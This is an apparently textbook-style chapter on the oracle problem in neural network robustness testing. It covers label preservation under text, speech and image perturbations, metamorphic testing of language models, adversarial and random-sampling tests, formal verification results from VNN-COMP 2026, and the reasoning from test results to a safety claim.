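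The most worrying error in checking label preservation is a judge that still reports the old class after an input has lost it. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how diffusion models work inside, used a vision-language model as an extra rater. In four of its five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In the fifth, the researchers had altered pictures of baseball bats until the annotators saw only a stick. The model still labelled 53 of those 114 objects as a clear bat, so as a judge of test inputs it would have wrongly confirmed the old label almost half the time.

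Asking several models does not remove the risk. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) gave three models a more subjective task than naming an object, which was to compare pairs of images. The models agreed with one another on 74 per cent of answers, while people agreed on only 54 per cent. Yet the models' majority verdict matched the human majority poorly, with a kappa of 0.15, half that of the best single model. People called the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, and the models did so in only 5. A majority vote does not correct an error that most of the models share, just as differential testing misses a fault that all the networks share.

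A tester can measure a judge's errors with modest effort by showing people a random sample of the failures it accepts. If the judge accepts 1,000 failures and people confirm that 40 of a sample of 100 are real faults, the total number of real faults is about 400, give or take roughly 100 at 95 per cent confidence. The sample has to come from the failures rather than from all the tests, because tests that have lost their original label are concentrated among the failures.

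## The same criterion for text, speech and control inputs

The pass criterion can be used for any type of input that has a distance, a threshold within which the true label stays the same, and a way to compare two outputs. Text makes all three harder. A pixel's brightness can change invisibly, but the smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole character. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A tester therefore has to show that the true label stays the same under changes that readers can see, and can't defend a threshold by saying that nobody would notice them.

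### Distances between texts

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. One of the film reviews that Morris and colleagues studied calls a film "hardly memorable". Suppose a tester has the shorter sentence "The film is hardly memorable", whose true label is "negative", and considers four changes:

| Change | True label | Edit distance | Words replaced or added |
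|---|---|---|---|
| "hardly" becomes "hard1y" | same | 1 | 1 |
| "hardly" becomes "highly" | reversed | 3 | 1 |
| "hardly" becomes "scarcely" | same | 4 | 1 |
| "is" becomes "is, I'm afraid," | same | 13 | 2 |

Replacing "hardly" with "highly" turns a complaint into praise, yet it takes fewer character edits than replacing "hardly" with its synonym "scarcely". Any threshold on character edits that allows "scarcely" therefore also allows "highly". Counting changed words doesn't separate them either, because each replacement changes one word.

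Many test generators therefore restrict which words they may swap. Some take synonyms from a dictionary-like database. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

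which is 1 when they point the same way. If both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a minimum cosine is an L2 threshold in another form. A minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.98 allows only 0.2.

Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can cause trouble here because they fit into the same sentences. TextFooler, a program for attacking text classifiers, uses word embeddings further trained to push opposites apart, but it still changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

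### Whether altered sentences keep their meaning

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge texts altered by TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack. Both programs swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset, and all the datasets were film or business reviews. Ten people compared each altered text with its original and rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the pass mark of 4.

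They then used human ratings to set the thresholds. Ratings of word pairs led them to a minimum cosine of 0.9 for swapped words, where TextFooler had allowed 0.5. They generated new examples at five sentence-level thresholds and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning had survived. With these limits and a grammar checker, the attack succeeded far less often:

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
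|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

Most of the failures TextFooler found therefore depended on lenient limits. That doesn't make them all false alarms, because a change of meaning need not change the label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, reports that when people classified original and altered film reviews, the labels agreed for 92 per cent of the sample. For example, a review that calls a film "sappy" instead of "romantic" can still recommend it. Conversely, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. The oracle depends on the label staying the same, so testers should ask people about the label.

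Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, asked annotators about labels for attacks on five standard language tasks. They report in their summary that around 90 per cent of the adversarial examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. This overstates the human evidence, because automatic filters had removed 77 to 85 per cent of the word-level examples before anyone read them. One filter dropped any example that failed to fool two other networks, which has no bearing on its label. The other dropped examples in which more than 15 per cent of the words had changed.

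Five people labelled each remaining example. The researchers kept it if at least four of them chose the same label and that label was the original one. These are the results for the examples people saw, calculated from the paper's averages over five word-level attacks:

| Task | Fewer than four agreed | Agreed on a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 36% | 18% | 47% |
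| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Does a statement follow from a text (MNLI)? | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Does a statement follow from a text (RTE)? | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The required level of agreement was high. A single annotator labelled 80.4 per cent of unaltered MNLI examples correctly, so if five such annotators made their mistakes independently, about a quarter of the unaltered examples would also fall short. The column of agreed new labels is better evidence against the oracle, because it covers cases where annotators agreed on a label other than the inherited one.

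Misspellings preserved the original label much more often than synonyms did. For film reviews, people agreed with the original label on 78 per cent of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which makes typing errors, and 37 per cent of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Readers can usually recover the intended word from a misspelling, but a wrong synonym is a real word with its own meaning. A threshold on edit distance is therefore more reasonable for a generator that produces only misspellings than for one that may turn "hardly" into "highly".

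### When the output is free text

A classifier picks from a fixed list, so a program can check exactly whether two labels match. A large language model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so the oracle has to determine whether two outputs agree. This may require another distance and threshold.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 561,000 tests on three language models. They altered inputs in 36 ways, for example by paraphrasing a text, misspelling words or adding an irrelevant sentence. Most of these alterations should not change the answer. For free-text answers, they counted two outputs as equivalent if the similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8. About 18 per cent of the tests failed.

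Three of the researchers divided up a sample of 967 failures and judged 62 per cent of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. In one case, a program had misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because two ways of saying that the answer was unknown were not scored as similar. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could also answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, both correctly.

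Cho and colleagues also used the datasets' correct answers to check what the tests missed. In about 27 per cent of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed, usually because the model repeated a similar mistake. In another 10 per cent, the original answer was wrong and the test failed. Comparing predictions therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers. Some of those answers may have been acceptable alternatives, since the check against the dataset used the same similarity score.

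Unlike the image classifiers in earlier sections, language models can answer the same input differently on different runs. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failing tests nine times each, and only 28 per cent failed on all ten runs. A tester can first run the unaltered input several times to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

#### Unstable answers or poor marking

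Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that crude marking causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models the same questions with twelve versions of the instructions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the standard automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model marked the answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

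The human check supports the marking but weakens the conclusion that models are stable. People marked 600 answers on each of six benchmarks, covering 50 questions with all twelve versions. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right with some versions and wrong with others. For the hardest science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. A robustness oracle judges individual answers, which can change in both directions while average accuracy stays level.

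Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured these individual changes with more control over the paraphrases. A language model rewrote each question, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed three checks:

1. It shared less than 80 per cent of its words with the original. This is a minimum distance, the reverse of the usual threshold, and it excludes trivial changes.
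2. A language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information.
3. A second network found that each version followed from the other, with a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

People checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases that both asked the same thing. The researchers also made each model answer deterministically, to remove random variation between runs.

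Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by at most five percentage points. One small model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 16.9 per cent both on the original wording and by majority vote across the versions of each question. But the majority verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original verdict for 23 per cent of the questions. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 94.0 per cent on school mathematics problems, but for 15 per cent of them it answered some versions correctly and others incorrectly.

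The last figure is sensitive to bad paraphrases, because one is enough to make a set look inconsistent. If 2 per cent of paraphrases changed the meaning of the question and each question had ten, about 18 per cent of the sets would contain at least one bad one, assuming independent errors. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions, so bad paraphrases probably do not explain the whole effect.

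#### Fixing the answer instead of the distance

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a change meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. They use this criterion instead of a distance threshold, which turns the assumption of truth proximity into a condition that people can check. A language model examined 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words. Of the cases judged, 99.8 per cent kept the crucial information. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the program only had to compare letters to check an answer.

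The most damaging word-level change still lowered GPT-5's accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points across six benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.5's by an average of 6.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual setting. Paraphrases did less harm to most models, possibly because the language model that wrote them also tidied up the questions. A single type of change altered the ranking of six other models in 63 per cent of cases.

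Applying two changes in succession reduced one model's accuracy by up to about 45 per cent. Checking changes individually doesn't guarantee that pairs are harmless, because a reader may understand a sentence with a misspelt word or a missing word but not one with both. Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared service offering 68 types of text change, notes that researchers usually write their own versions of these changes and that small differences between versions affect the scores.

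### Speech

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements taken many thousands of times a second, often stored as whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. The usual norms therefore apply unchanged. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, reports L-infinity limits of 100 and 400 in earlier attacks. It describes a change of 500 as fairly perceptible, though not enough to mask the speech completely.

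Researchers often convert the size of a change into decibels. If S is the intensity of a sound, x the recording and δ the change, the relative loudness is

10 log₁₀(S(δ) / S(x)).

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) measures attacks on speech-to-text systems by the loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels, though it describes this measure as possibly imperfect. A change with a thousandth of the recording's intensity scores −30 dB.

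Loudness doesn't determine whether the words are the same. Suppose someone says "Cancel the flights" in a two-second recording with 16,000 numbers per second and a typical (root-mean-square) size of 3,000. The final "s" lasts a tenth of a second and has a typical size of 300. Removing it changes the instruction to "Cancel the flight", and the relative loudness of the change is

10 log₁₀((1,600 × 300²) / (32,000 × 3,000²)) ≈ −33 decibels.

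A steady hiss with the same total energy would have a typical size of only 67 and would leave every word intact. Doubling the volume of the whole recording also changes no words, but the change is as loud as the recording itself and so scores 0 decibels. Speaking more slowly changes almost every number in the list. A limit of −30 decibels would accept the recording with the missing "s" and reject the louder and slower recordings.

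Listening tests show that people often hear a change without mistaking the words. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82 per cent of the original recordings as clean, compared with 36 per cent of versions with noise hidden behind louder sounds and 2 per cent of versions built to survive playback through a loudspeaker. People still transcribed the speech correctly under every attack, so a threshold based on whether people could hear the change would have excluded many valid tests.

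The tester can check an altered recording directly by having people transcribe it, which is how a later study, also called *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), defines a successful attack. The standard measure for comparing transcripts is word error rate, the edit distance in whole words divided by the length of the correct transcript. As with text, a small distance can hide a large change in meaning, since leaving "not" out of a twenty-word instruction gives an error rate of only 5 per cent.

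### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice depends on its previous advice and six measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are at similar heights. It gives one of five answers: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original system looks up the best answer in tables of scores. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while a proposed set of 45 neural networks approximates them in about 3 megabytes.

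Each of the 45 networks covers one previous answer and one range of the time measurement, which leaves five inputs. A tester can therefore cover the input space far more thoroughly than with images. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a grid of 50⁵ references (about 313 million) puts every possible input within an L-infinity distance of 0.01 from a reference. The same spacing for MNIST digits would take 50⁷⁸⁴ references.

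The threshold can also have a physical justification. If the sensors measure distance to within 50 feet, a tester can reasonably test the network with distances that are off by 50 feet. The tester should set a separate limit for each input, because a single threshold on a common scale obscures how large an error it allows in each. If distance is scaled over 60,000 feet and direction over 360 degrees, a threshold of 0.01 allows errors of 600 feet and 3.6 degrees.

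The tables supply the correct advice for every input they list, so the tester can check the network's advice at those inputs without relying on a neighbouring input's label. Distance matters only for inputs that fall between the entries. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that divides the input space into boxes along the table's own values and checks the network's possible advice in each box against the table. In an earlier study of that method, two sets of networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent.

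#### Where the right advice changes

Even in ACAS Xu, a small distance doesn't guarantee the same answer. If the other aircraft is slightly to the right, the best advice may be to turn left, and if it is slightly to the left, to turn right. Images of a 4 and a 9 usually have unreadable or doubtful images between them, but in ACAS Xu every input in between is a real situation with a best answer, so the regions for "left" and "right" touch. However small the threshold, some references lie so close to the border that the correct advice changes within that distance.

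Suppose that an aircraft θ degrees to the right gives "turn left" a score of 10 + θ and "turn right" a score of 10 − θ, and that the threshold is 2 degrees:

| Reference | Test input | Advice expected from the reference | Best advice for the test input | Margin over the other turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° right | 19° right | left | left | 38 |
| 0.5° right | 0.5° left | left | right | 1 |

In the second row, a network that gives the best advice fails the test. The scores offer a remedy that image labels do not. If Q(x′, a) is the score of advice a, the tester can pass the network when

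max over a of Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, F̂(x′)) ≤ m,

where m is the largest loss of score the tester will accept. With m = 2, either turn passes in the second row, but only "left" passes in the first. If the scores vary smoothly, the two best answers are nearly equal at the border, so the rule is lenient only where the choice matters least.

A small loss on one decision can still be part of a dangerous sequence, because each turn affects the next situation and the advice that follows. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported simulations in which networks performed as well as the table. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions instead of sampling encounters. They found that the networks for an early prototype could allow a collision even when the sensors were perfect,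 the aircraft followed the advice instantly and the intruder flew straight.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the tables into a logical structure that gives exactly the same advice. This avoids approximating the tables with a neural network, so there is no network to test against them.

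## Testing a neighbourhood and proving it

Local robustness is a claim about every input within distance b of a reference, so a single failed test refutes it. If the test image has the same true label as the reference, the failure also proves that the network misclassifies that image. A passed test rules out a mistake only on the image tested.

The number of images it leaves open is enormous. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Under the usual L-infinity threshold of 8/255, each value can move by up to 8 levels in either direction. That gives 17 possibilities per value, so the neighbourhood contains up to

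17^3072 ≈ 10^3780

distinct images. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room to move, but even if every value were at one end of the scale, there would be 9^3072, or about 10^2931. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

A tester can learn how the network handles the untested images by searching for failures, sampling at random, or reasoning about the network's arithmetic.

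### Searching for the worst image

An adversarial attack follows the network's gradient towards a failure. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack in L-infinity, starts from the reference and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on the current image and compute its loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the right answer.
2. Find out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
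3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than b from where it started.
5. Stop if the network's answer is wrong.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network at 4/255 and needed a median of three rounds. Some images take thousands, so the usual advice is to allow at least 1,000. When the attack fails, it often cycles through the same few images. Each round depends only on the current image, so the attack can never leave the cycle. Doldo and colleagues stopped the attack once it began to cycle, which saved up to 96 per cent of the computation without changing any result. The cycle proves that this search will never succeed from this starting point with this step size, but a different search might still find a failure in the same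 neighbourhood.

Attacks therefore give only an upper limit on robustness. As Scionis and colleagues point out, a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and we can't tell which from the score alone. They combine many attacks and, for each image, keep the smallest successful change that any of them finds. In L1, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 networks with a budget of 4,000 passes through the network, and on all 13 with 12,000. Even so, the comparison is with the best attacks in their collection, and a smaller change than any of these attacks found may still succeed.

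Comparing networks by attack scores can also be unfair. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that developers often train a network against a particular attack, so its ranking under that attack may differ from its ranking by true robustness.

A search for failures can miss many of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 60 artificial problems, some of which contain failures that the designers deliberately made hard for gradient attacks to find. A simple tool that searched by projected gradient descent found none of these failures, while the competition's winner, which combines search with proof, found 45. Because the designers hid the failures, we cannot infer from this result how often attacks miss failures in ordinary networks.

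### Sampling at random

Random sampling measures how common failures are. Suppose a tester draws changes from a fixed distribution, such as uniform noise of up to b in every colour value, and each draw has probability p of making the network fail. If the draws are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants enough passes that such a run would be unlikely, with probability at most α, if the failure probability were p or higher:

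(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 and 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), n is 29,956 tests, all of which must pass. At this confidence n is roughly 3/p, so ruling out a failure rate a tenth as high takes ten times as many tests.

This covers only one reference image. Repeating it for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 300 million runs, and the 5 per cent risk applies to each image separately. If every image had a failure probability of exactly 0.0001, about 500 would still pass all their tests. To make the claim for all 10,000 images at once with 95 per cent confidence, the tester can divide α by 10,000, which raises n to about 122,000 per image. Even then, p is still the failure rate under artificial noise around chosen images, which can be very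 different from the failure rate in use.

#### How rare failures escape

Adversarial examples can be far rarer than one in 10,000 and still be easy for an attacker to find. For example, a classifier might add up the 3,072 colour values of an image, half of them with a minus sign, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. An image might have a total of 10, with each value allowed to change by up to 0.03.

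An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction lowers the total by 3,072 × 0.03, or about 92, which is nine times as much as necessary. Random changes mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total under uniform noise is

0.03 × √(3,072/3) = 0.96,

so noise would have to shift the total by more than ten standard deviations to change the answer. The probability of that is below 10^−23, and all 30,000 random tests would almost certainly pass. Yet even a share of 10^−24 of the 10^3780 images in a neighbourhood would be 10^3756 images.

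Real networks behave in a similar way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained networks under attack and under random noise. These are three versions of one network for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct under uniform noise up to 0.03 | Correct under uniform noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
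| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| With attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The two noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. For about 90 per cent of those images, the ordinary network was still right on at least 99 per cent of copies with noise of up to 0.03. Yet AutoAttack made it misclassify practically every image. A tester who relied on random noise could have reported the ordinary network as almost perfectly robust.

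Testers can estimate much smaller probabilities if they use the network's scores as well as its labels. Webb and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2018, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The network fails when this difference reaches zero. Webb's estimator, multi-level splitting, works towards zero in stages. In a simple version, the tester keeps the 10% of random changes that come closest to a failure, generates new ones from them, and repeats. If this takes eight stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million, after perhaps a few thousand runs per stage. The result is still an estimate, and it can be too low if the difference doesn't rise towards zero around a small pocket of failures.

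### Probabilistic robustness

Researchers have turned the sampled quantity into a measure in its own right. The probabilistic robustness of a network at x is the probability that a random change δ leaves the answer correct:

PR(x) = P(F̂(x + δ) = F(x)).

Supporters of requiring robustness to most changes argue that many applications only need failures to be rare enough. This kind of robustness may also be easier to achieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problem, a network can reach it with no more training data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy. Robustness to every change, by contrast, can require an arbitrarily large amount of data.

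Zhang and colleagues found that training against attacks usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, which is consistent with the table. They cautiously propose that these separate methods may have little practical use. However, the attack-trained network was 11 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. A developer who expects sensor noise but no attackers might reasonably prefer the network trained with noise.

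Mu and Lim object that the measure is hard to interpret. A tester must choose a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level, because sampling only estimates the failure rate. Both choices affect the result and need to be justified.

The distribution of the noise matters too. For the ordinary network at a noise level of 0.12, Zhang and colleagues measured 47.07 per cent with uniform noise, 30.6 per cent with Gaussian noise and 29.79 per cent with Laplace noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know the real distribution. They propose to consider a whole set of possible distributions and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them gives. They prove that

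worst-case robustness ≤ non-parametric robustness ≤ probabilistic robustness

for any single distribution in the set. If the set is unrestricted, it includes distributions that always produce the same change, and the lowest value equals worst-case robustness. The tester's judgement therefore moves from the choice of a distribution to the choice of a set. In practice, Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution by adjusting a mixture of bell curves. Like an attack, this search can stop short of the worst case and make the network look more robust than it is.

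### Proving a property of every input

Formal verification analyses whole ranges of inputs at once instead of testing inputs one by one. A verifier proves that a property holds, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

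and it answers "seven" if the margin h₁ − h₂ is above zero and "one" otherwise. The reference is (0.6, 0.35), whose true label is "seven" and whose margin is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The verifier gives each input a range and carries the ranges through the network, using the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ to find the lowest possible margin:

| Quantity | Range at b = 0.1 | Range at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
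| x₁ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| x₂ | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0.75 to 1.15 | 0.55 to 1.35 |
| h₂ | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.65 |
| Margin | 0.30 to 1.10 | −0.10 to 1.35 |

At b = 0.1 the margin is always positive, so the network classifies every input in the neighbourhood as "seven". A few additions and subtractions are enough to prove this, although the neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs.

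At b = 0.2 the network is still robust, with a true lowest margin of 0.30, but the interval method can't prove it because the calculated range includes negative margins. The method is too pessimistic because it lets x₁ be 0.4 in the first neuron and 0.8 in the second at the same time.

One remedy is to split the neighbourhood. If the verifier treats x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₁ from 0.6 to 0.8 separately, the lowest margin in each half is 0.10, which completes the proof. Another is to keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. The verifier replaces the bend in h₂ with a straight line that is never below it:

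h₂ ≤ 0.8125 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.15).

Substituting this into the margin gives a lower limit of 0.225 without any splitting.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. A neuron whose total can be positive or negative within the neighbourhood creates two cases, so 50 such neurons create up to 2^50 combinations, about 10^15. Huang and colleagues note that verification is NP-hard even for simple properties, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

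#### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. These are its results on five sets of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
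| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 set has only 18 problems, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change, so the result doesn't mean that the tool can verify such a network at the usual thresholds. The transformers are tiny, but their arithmetic is harder to bound, and more than a third of their problems remained unresolved at 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. For the transformers and the ResNets, the designers had already removed problems that a basic method could prove, so these shares are for a harder set of problems.

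Combining proofs with counterexamples puts a lower and an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make proofs easier, which α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 test images each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the unsettled images to the proved ones gives the upper limit:

| CIFAR-10 network | Threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Unsettled | Limits on robust accuracy |
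|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher proved figure, but the wide network could be more robust, depending on the images that are still undecided. At 8/255, few images are undecided, but both networks misclassify more than 40 per cent of the unaltered photographs.

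Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Second-placed Vibecheck had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result may be unreliable, because ACT made ten errors elsewhere and the designers had removed most transformer problems with counterexamples, leaving few that could reveal a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

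Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. An input extremely close to the border between two classes can therefore get different answers on different machines.

### The premise inside the proof

Even a flawless verifier depends on truth proximity, the oracle's assumption that valid inputs within b of a reference share its true label. The verifier proves that the network gives the reference's label throughout the neighbourhood. It cannot check whether that label is correct there, because it works from the network's weights, and F is a matter of human judgement. The competition's local robustness problems also assume truth proximity, since any answer other than the centre image's label counts as a violation. So does probabilistic robustness, which measures how often the network gives noisy copies the reference's label.

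Suppose people read inputs to the two-neuron network as "seven" only when x₂ is above 0.2. The proof at b = 0.1 is unaffected, because x₂ is never below 0.25 there. At b = 0.2, x₂ can be as low as 0.15, so the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies every input with x₂ between 0.15 and 0.2. If a developer corrected the network's outputs for those inputs, the verifier would report a counterexample. The same problem occurred in practice with the certified MNIST network whose labels differed from people's on most handmade digits.

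Proofs about text depend on the same assumption. One set in the competition contains 1,080 problems about sentences, including questions that ask whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers generated variants meant to keep its meaning, converted the sentence and its variants into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The network had to give every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Nobody has checked whether other sentences in the box should have the same label.

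Verification avoids the problem when engineers can state the requirement without relying on the label of a nearby input. Some of the competition's networks estimate quantities for databases and video streaming, and one requirement is that a larger input must produce a larger output. This applies to any two inputs, however far apart they are. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this benchmark set.

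## From passed tests to a claim of safety

Tests and proofs under the robustness oracle both concern the neighbourhoods of chosen reference inputs. A claim of safety concerns the people around a working machine. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe a chain of methods that leads from one to the other. Each claim in such a chain needs evidence that the previous one does not provide:

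| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network is right close to the tested references | test results, and grounds for thinking that the true label holds within b |
| It is right on the inputs it meets in use | how often each kind of input occurs, and results for kinds that lie far from every reference |
| It fails rarely enough | a failure rate with a stated confidence, and a target to compare it with |
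| The whole system rarely harms anyone | what the rest of the system does after a wrong answer |

The oracle provides evidence only for the first claim.

### A sign classifier in a car

Consider a car whose camera sends pictures of road signs to a classifier. The tester has 5,000 labelled photographs, all taken on dry days, and makes 20 slightly altered copies of each. The network passes all 100,000 tests. On the road, snow partly hides 2 per cent of stop signs, and the network misreads 30 per cent of those. It reads every other stop sign correctly. Its failure rate on stop signs is then

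0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006,

or 6 in 1,000. A car that meets five stop signs a day would miss one about every 33 days. A snow-covered sign is much further than b from any photograph of a dry one, so another million tests around the same photographs would not reveal the problem.

A second network fails 10,000 of the same tests. In half of these failures it reads a "parking" sign as "no parking", which makes no difference because this car never parks itself. The other half depend on a precise pattern of tiny changes across the whole picture, which weather, dirt and sensor noise practically never produce. On the road, this network reads every stop sign correctly, even under snow. It is the safer of the two, although the test results suggest the opposite. (If an attacker could alter the camera's pictures, the second group of failures would matter a great deal.)

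Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction with traffic lights. Mistaking red for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay. A plain comparison of labels counts both errors, but they recommend counting only the safety-related ones when the aim is a safety claim.

### Weighting the tests by use

The second claim in the chain depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine it with robustness tests to estimate λ, the probability that a network misclassifies the next input. In principle,

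λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

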